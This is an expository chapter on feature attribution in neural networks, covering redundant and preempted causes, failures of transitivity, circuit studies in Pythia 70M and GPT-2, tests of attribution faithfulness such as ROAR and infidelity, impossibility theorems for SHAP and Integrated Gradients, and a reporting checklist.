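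People tend to repeat what they most want a reader to notice, so these errors may fall on the most important facts in a prompt. Mueller makes a similar point about components when he considers the objection that missing a few causes is acceptable. He suggests that some kinds of information may have more backups than others, so the missed causes may not be a random sample.

Nobody seems to have measured how often repeated facts distort attributions of real prompts. A fact can also be repeated in different words. In an email, "the day before Friday's launch" gives the same information as "Thursday."

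The model might have used only one of the two sentences. Dyrkolbotn proposes a *principle of presumption* for such cases, which treats a possible cause as preempted only if there is independent evidence that it was. By that standard, both sentences share the credit unless, for example, patching shows that the model used no information from one of them.

Deleting or adding one sentence at a time sometimes fails to show which sentences affect the output. Suppose a model needs a man's year of birth and today's date to work out his age, and the prompt states each twice. Deleting any one of the four sentences changes nothing, because its copy remains. Adding any one to a prompt that contains none of them also changes nothing, because the other fact is missing. Deleting random sets of sentences would identify all four, since some deletions remove both copies of one fact and keep the other fact.

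A search over sets would find the pairs too, but it takes a lot of computation. The article about Antarctica in the ContextCite example had 98 sentences, which form 4,753 pairs and 152,096 sets of three. An analyst could avoid most of this work by grouping sentences that state the same fact and deleting each group at once, but she might miss redundancy she didn't expect.

### When dependence does not pass along a chain

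Mueller's second argument uses Ned Hall's story of a hiker who jumps out of the way of a falling boulder. If the boulder had not fallen, she would not have jumped, and if she had not jumped, she would have died. So her survival depends on the jump, and the jump depends on the boulder. But her survival does not depend on the boulder, because she would also have survived if it had not fallen.

Halpern, in *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive*, gives conditions under which this can't happen. Suppose B passes the but-for test as a cause of C, and A passes it as a cause of B. Then A also passes it as a cause of C if:

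- for every value that B can take, some value of A would produce it; and
- every causal path from A to C goes through B.

Since C depends on B, some other value of B would change C. By the first condition, some value of A would give B that value. By the second, A can affect C only through B, so giving A that value changes C too.

The boulder fails the second condition because it also threatens the hiker directly. Another of Halpern's examples, from Michael McDermott, fails the first condition. A dog bites a man's right hand, so he presses a detonator with his left. The bite caused him to use his left hand, and the explosion depended on his pressing the detonator, but the bomb would have exploded without the bite. No value of the variable "the dog bites" would have stopped him from pressing the detonator.

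The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If A affects C along several paths, dependence still carries through unless the effects happen to cancel.

Mueller expects both conditions to fail in most networks. Many neurons together determine the value of B, so changing one earlier neuron can rarely produce every value that B might take. A dense network also has many paths around any single neuron. He makes an exception for a *bottleneck* that all the information must pass through, and suggests the whole running total at the end of a layer as an example.

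However, a bottleneck does not guarantee that dependence carries through. In the story of the dog, the button is a bottleneck because the bite can affect the bomb only through it, but dependence still fails. Similarly, a neuron might change the running total in a way that does not affect later layers. The output depends on the total, and the total depends on the neuron, but the output does not depend on the neuron.

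Cancellation can produce the same result. Suppose neuron A adds 1 to the output, and neuron B responds to A by subtracting 1. The output depends on B, and B depends on A, but removing A leaves the output unchanged. The counterweights in language models have a similar structure but usually cancel only part of the effect.

Methods such as CAGE, which pass credit from the prompt through the model's own sentences, could credit an input that the final answer does not depend on. Suppose a prompt contains the false hint that 17 × 24 = 418. The model writes, "The hint is wrong, because the product is 408," and then uses 408 in its final answer. The hint caused the correction, and with the hint present, the answer depends on the correction, since without it the model might have used 418. But if the model would also have found 408 without the hint, the answer does not depend on the hint. CAGE could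 still give the hint credit for the correct answer, because it multiplies the weights of the two steps. The analyst can check this by deleting the hint and having the model write the whole answer again.

### Number succession in Pythia 70M

If dependence does not reliably carry through a causal chain, an analyst who keeps only the components that change the output may lose the steps that explain them. Mueller illustrates this with Pythia 70M, a small language model that predicts "4" after a list with items numbered 1, 2 and 3. Samuel Marks and colleagues had already used sparse autoencoders to map the features behind this prediction. They found that the model combines a mechanism that continues numerical sequences in general with one that copies patterns from earlier in the text.

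In their map, the general mechanism appears at a feature in layer 3 with no arrows leading into it. The map therefore did not explain how the model recognised a sequence. Mueller repeated the analysis with the same method but made that feature's value the target instead of the model's output. The new map contained earlier features that the first had left out:

- In layer 0, features detect particular numbers.
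- In layer 1, features detect series of numbers in any order.
- In layer 2, features detect increasing series.

A parallel route runs from features for commas, through features for commas inside lists of numbers, to features for comma-separated lists. The new map makes it more credible that the layer-3 feature continues sequences, and suggests that it responds mainly to numbers.

Mueller calls the study an anecdote. He labelled the features by hand and examined only one target on one group of texts. The autoencoders provided nearly 600,000 features, too many to remove one at a time, so he estimated their effects from gradients and kept those above a threshold. A feature missing from the first map may therefore have had a small effect on the output rather than none. The study shows that choosing the output as the target can hide intermediate steps, but it does not demonstrate a chain whose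 last step does not depend at all on its first.

### What the remedies cost

Mueller suggests searching over sets of components. Testing every set is impossible, so he considers *greedy* search a reasonable compromise. A greedy search picks the component with the largest effect, keeps it in the set, and then looks for the next. But if two components are perfect substitutes, removing only one has no effect, so a greedy search that works by removal provides no basis for picking either.

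Preemption is easier to handle because the main component usually has some effect, so a search can start from it. Gong and colleagues remove a known set of components, then look for others whose removal now does more damage. For the 141 remaining heads in GPT-2 small, this takes 284 model evaluations. The method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When the search started from the wrong three heads, chosen to cause similar damage when removed, the figure fell to about 40%.

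The results were weaker beyond that well-studied example. Across 12 tests with various groups of heads, the correlation between the rankings and how much each head actually compensated averaged only 0.12. In all eight other models, the selected heads completed an explanation better than random heads did, but they outperformed the model's next-strongest heads of the same type in only five.

Even a successful search may not give scores that sum to the total effect. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the values of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, the margin fell by 3.68, less than when they replaced only the 26 heads in the known circuit. Some of the other heads must have made the damage worse when they kept their normal values.

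Mueller handles chains by keeping some *local dependencies*, components that affect an intermediate step even if they barely affect the output. It is hard to decide where to stop, because each new component has causes of its own and the map soon becomes unreadable. In the Pythia study, the new map also included features that respond to numbers inside citations. These probably came from the many citations in that group of texts and explain little about how the model continues a list.

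To remove such features, Mueller recommends using more varied data and then testing the explanation on a separate dataset that differs in a controlled way. For example, testing on numbered lists without citations would show whether the model needs the citation features to continue a sequence. Someone has to build these datasets, and the test can only remove unnecessary features, not find missing ones. The test is also better suited to explaining how a model handles a task in general than to attributing one output. If the original text contained a citation and the model used it, the citation was a cause of that output, even if the model can continue other lists without one.

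## Testing whether an attributed feature is a cause

An attribution can be wrong about the model it describes. Researchers check attributions by building data with known causes, comparing the attributions with human judgement, or editing the input to see whether the output changes as predicted. These checks test different things, so an attribution can pass one and fail another.

### Data with known causes

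In *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, Khademi and Honavar (2020) generated 1,000 cases with twelve features each. A coin flip set each case's label to 1 or 0. The first three features (f1, f2 and f3) took values near 1 if the label was 1 and near −1 if it was 0. The other nine varied around 0 regardless of the label.

Khademi and Honavar used the data design and trained network from Chattopadhyay and colleagues. They recorded the network's output for each case and estimated each feature's effect from these records alone. For each feature, they weighted the cases to remove its correlation with the other features, then measured how the output varied with that feature. They tried six ways of choosing the weights.

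All six methods gave significant effects for f1, f2 and f3. The paper reports no effect for the other nine features, but its table gives f12 a p-value of 0.04 under four of the six methods, which is below the paper's threshold of 0.05. This is probably due to chance, because if nine features have no effect and the tests are independent, at least one will have a p-value below 0.05 about 37% of the time.

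The study shows that the method can distinguish predictive features from noise, but not that the network uses all three predictive features. Any one of them predicts the label almost perfectly, so a network that used only f1 would be nearly as accurate as one that used all three. In the experiment described earlier, Chattopadhyay and colleagues' recurrent network did not use the third value in data of this kind. If Khademi and Honavar used the same network, the significant effect they found for f3 is an error.

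Weighting can't solve this problem, because the records contain almost no cases with f1 near 1 and f2 near −1. The estimates were also unstable, ranging from 0.62 to 2.53 for f1.

Khademi and Honavar could run the network on any input, so they could have tested the three features directly by setting them to each of the eight combinations of 1 and −1 and comparing the outputs. Changing one feature at a time might not be enough. If all three features start with the same value, a network that follows the majority will give the same answer after any single change.

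### Planting a cause in the network

A stronger test uses a network whose output has a known cause. Sarpong and Commey describe one such protocol, which Bastings and colleagues developed for text classifiers. The researcher adds an artificial clue to the training texts, checks that the trained model relies on it, and only then tests whether an attribution method ranks the clue near the top.

A researcher could insert the word "zebra" into most of the positive beer reviews used to train a network. If adding "zebra" to a negative review then turns the output positive, the network uses the word, and a good attribution method should give it a high score in that review. The twelve-feature study does not include this check of whether the network uses a feature.

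A planted word is easy to find because it is a single strong cause with no substitutes. A method that finds it could still miss an influence spread across the text or a fact that the text states twice.

Another check, by Adebayo and colleagues, doesn't require knowing the true cause beforehand. The researcher replaces the network's weights with random numbers, or trains the network on shuffled labels, and computes the attribution again. If the attribution barely changes, it does not depend on what the network learned. Sarpong and Commey report that guided backpropagation, which alters the gradient calculation to produce sharper heatmaps, failed both versions of the check. Passing is much weaker evidence than failing, because an attribution can change with the weights and still credit the wrong features.

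### Agreement with human annotators

Many evaluations compare attributions with evidence that people have marked. For images, the *pointing game* checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box that someone drew around the object. For text, researchers often use the F1 score, as in the rationalization experiments.

These measures test plausibility. Suppose annotators mark the smell sentence as the evidence for a good smell, and an attribution method explains the taste-only classifier. The method's F1 is 0 if it correctly selects the taste sentence and 100 if it wrongly selects the smell sentence. A method that correctly identified the snow as the cause of the answer "wolf" would also fail the pointing game.

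According to Sarpong and Commey, attribution methods that do well in tests of the model's behaviour often fail to find the words that people marked in ERASER, a collection of texts. Either the methods are wrong or the models use different evidence from people, and we can't tell which by measuring how much the methods' choices overlap with the marked words.

Human annotation is more useful for questions about the label, because annotators can judge reasonably well which text a smell rating depends on. It can also help after other tests have shown that an attribution is faithful, because low overlap between the attribution and the annotated text then suggests that the model relies on the wrong evidence.

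### Deletion and insertion

Deletion and insertion tests need no annotators. In a deletion test, the analyst removes features from the input one step at a time, from the highest score to the lowest, and records the output after each step. In an insertion test, she starts from a baseline, such as a blurred image or an empty text, and restores the features in the same order. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion. Analysts usually summarize each test by plotting the output against the share of features removed or restored and measuring the area under the curve.

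Suppose a classifier starts a review's score at 0.1, then adds 0.6 for praise of the taste and 0.2 for praise of the smell. A remark about the bottle adds nothing. The table compares two rankings, with the width of each graph scaled to 1.

| Ranking | Scores during deletion | Area | Scores during insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste, smell, bottle | 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.7 |
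| Bottle, smell, taste | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.3 |

The first ranking does better on both tests, as it should. The tests rightly focus on the input's effect on the output, but they have three main faults.

Deleting features can create inputs that never occur, a problem shared by marginal Shapley values. The output might then fall because the input is strange, even if the deleted features were unimportant. Comparing the result with random deletions helps, but random deletions can make the input strange in different ways than the deletion being tested.

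Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called *remove and retrain*, or ROAR. They delete the top-ranked features from every example, train a new model on what remains, and compare its accuracy with that of a model trained after random deletions. Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests, because the new model was trained on inputs with missing features.

But ROAR can reject a correct attribution when features are redundant. Suppose a network trained on the twelve-feature data uses only f1, and an attribution correctly ranks f1 first. If the researcher deletes f1 from every case and trains a new network, it can learn to use f2 and be almost as accurate as before. The correct attribution would then look no better than a random one. ROAR tests whether the deleted features held information about the label that the others lack, which depends on the data rather than on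 the original network.

The second fault is that the result depends on the replacement value. If an image classifier recognises a car by its black tyres, "deleting" the tyres by painting them black changes almost nothing, but painting them grey might change the answer. The background-swap experiments required a similar choice of new scenery.

The third fault is that a test can favour methods that resemble it. Yeh and colleagues' *infidelity* measure makes this easy to see. It is the average squared difference between the change that the scores predict and the actual change:

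E[(I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²],

where φ is the list of scores and I is a random change to the input. For any chosen distribution of changes, a least-squares fit to those same changes gives the lowest possible infidelity. A method that fits its scores in this way is therefore guaranteed to win.

For the earlier "or" classifier and a review that praises both smell and taste, the table gives the infidelity of three attributions under three ways of deleting sentences.

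| Score for each sentence | Delete one sentence | Delete each with probability ½ | Delete both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0 |

A different attribution has the lowest infidelity under each way of deleting features. The attributions of zero come from the but-for test, and the attributions of one half are Shapley values. All three attributions describe the same classifier, so their ranking by infidelity mostly reflects which deletions the evaluator chose.

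### What a complete attribution can't reveal

Another approach is to ask what anyone could infer from even the most carefully computed scores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers a user who wants to know how a model behaves near one input, such as whether a small rise in an applicant's income would raise or lower the model's output. The user sees the attribution but can't run the model.

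Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score is the one it would get if its function were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. (Conditional Shapley values lack this kind of linearity when features are correlated, since they can credit a feature whose function is zero.)

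The theorem also makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about. Second, the set of possible models includes ones that behave in either way inside the neighbourhood and follow simple piecewise-linear functions outside it. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

Suppose the user has to decide between "rising" and "falling". Let *specificity* be the lowest chance of a correct answer over all the rising models, and *sensitivity* the lowest chance over all the falling ones. For any rule that uses only the attribution, the theorem states that

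specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule can guarantee anything better than guessing.

The reason is clear with a single feature. Let its actual value be 0 and its baseline value 1, and suppose the user asks about changes of up to 0.1. Here are three possible models, each with straight lines between the points shown:

| Model | Output at −0.1 | Output at 0 | Output at 0.1 | Output at 1 | Score |
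|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Flat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Falling | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Completeness fixes the score at 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 in every case, so the user can't tell from the score which model they have. The same construction works with more features, because linearity allows us to treat each feature's function separately.

The score of 0.3 correctly measures the effect of changing the feature from its baseline value to its actual value. It is a mistake to interpret it as the effect of small changes near the input.

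Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem does not apply to them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient can reliably show whether a model is sensitive to a feature if the neighbourhood is small enough.

The guarantee concerns the worst case, and a user might do better with typical models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They asked whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients and related methods sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images. Both questions concerned changes of up to 10% of a feature's range, which favours methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input. The image tests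 also treated each pixel as a separate feature, and few people need to know the effect of a single pixel.

The theorem does not cover one of the paper's own examples, in which researchers concluded from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility rules for cancer trials had no effect on the results. The proof assumes that features vary continuously, but a trial either applies a rule or does not. The theorem would not cover deleting whole sentences from a prompt for the same reason. The researchers' conclusion is still unreliable, because a Shapley value is an average in which positive and negative effects can cancel.

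### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and running the model to answer it. To find out whether an X-ray classifier responds to a watermark, for example, one can vary the watermark's pixels at random and see whether the output changes.

They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a response of more than 1% to a 5% change over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. This assumes ten pixels and a model whose output never changes by more than its input does. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels because the test has to find a response to any combination of small changes. An analyst who only wants to know whether removing the watermark changes this diagnosis needs one more run, although the result will depend on what she replaces the watermark with.

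### Later results

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader negative result that includes gradients. The paper calls an explanation *informative* if it narrows the functions the model could be to a less complex set, with complexity measured by how well functions in the set can fit random labels. A gradient is not informative if the model could be any differentiable function, because changing the slope at one point need not noticeably change the function elsewhere. Marginal SHAP scores are not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth.

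Both become informative under stronger assumptions, such as limits on the function's slope and curvature or on the depth of the tree. A developer could also show that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input. These results are consistent with the earlier finding about gradients. A gradient gives the exact slope at one point, which may be all the user wants, but it does not restrict what the function does elsewhere.

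*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes a different failure, in which scores for single features can't represent even some very simple functions with one group of correlated features. The paper also gives a positive result for group scores, which supports replacing correlated features together.

Correlated features also cause trouble when someone retrains a model, because one network trained on the twelve-feature data might rely on f1 and the next on f2. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that no ranking of such features can at once reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties. They report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, although this figure comes from a preprint and needs independent checking. They propose averaging the scores of at least 25 models and accepting ties. That average describes what the training procedure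 tends to produce, but someone refused a loan by a particular network needs that network's own ranking, even if retraining would change it.

The 2022 theorem limits what a user can infer from SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores. Caraker and colleagues also misdescribe it as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but these methods have both.

### A checklist for reporting attributions

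Several of these disputes arise because papers leave out details that affect the scores. In one study that Sarpong and Commey cite, changing the baseline of Integrated Gradients from zero to the average reversed the sign of most features' scores. They propose ten items that every study using additive attributions should report, though no standards body has adopted the list.

To see how it works, suppose an analyst has access to the taste-only classifier but doesn't know how it works. A review praises both smell and taste, and the classifier calls it positive. She wants to test the claim that the praise for the taste caused this answer. Using the 1,000 beer reviews, she could report:

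| Item | Report for the beer review |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | The deployed classifier; 1 for "positive", 0 for "negative"; one review |
| 2. Features and display | The smell sentence and the taste sentence; signed scores, with no smoothing |
| 3. Baseline | The 1,000 reviews, with an average output of 0.5 |
| 4. Meaning of "missing" | A sentence from a random review replaces the missing one, whatever the other sentence says (the marginal version) |
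| 5. Combinations tested | Both orders of adding the two sentences |
| 6. Guaranteed properties | The scores add up to 0.5, and an unused sentence gets 0 |
| 7. Approximation | None; the calculation covers every case |
| 8. Sanity check | For a different classifier that reads only smell, the scores change from 0 for smell and 0.5 for taste to 0.5 and 0 |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Replacing the taste praise with a complaint changes the output from 1 to 0, while replacing the smell praise changes nothing; rewording either sentence without changing its verdict leaves the scores the same |
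| 10. Known weaknesses | The two sentences agree in 82% of reviews, so some replacements produce uncommon combinations |

The ninth item is the strongest evidence for the claim because it compares the actual review with an edited one. From the first eight, a reader can learn what the scores of 0 and 0.5 mean and how to reproduce them. The sentences disagree in 180 of the reviews, so the uncommon combinations in the last row do occur in real data, and the weakness is mild here.

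Completing the checklist does not guarantee that a claim is true, because authors may choose their own faithfulness measure and the list sets no threshold for failure. In a sample report for a credit model, Sarpong and Commey give an infidelity of 0.012. Its square root is 0.11, so the attribution scores typically mispredict changes in the probability of default by about 11 percentage points, which many lenders would consider a large error.

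The analyst can guard against this by writing down in advance which result would refute her claim. Here, the claim would have failed if the classifier had still called the review positive after she replaced the praise for the taste, unless another part of the review could have produced the same answer. She can then report that this review's praise for the taste, rather than a complaint about it, made the classifier answer "positive", and that the praise for the smell made no difference.
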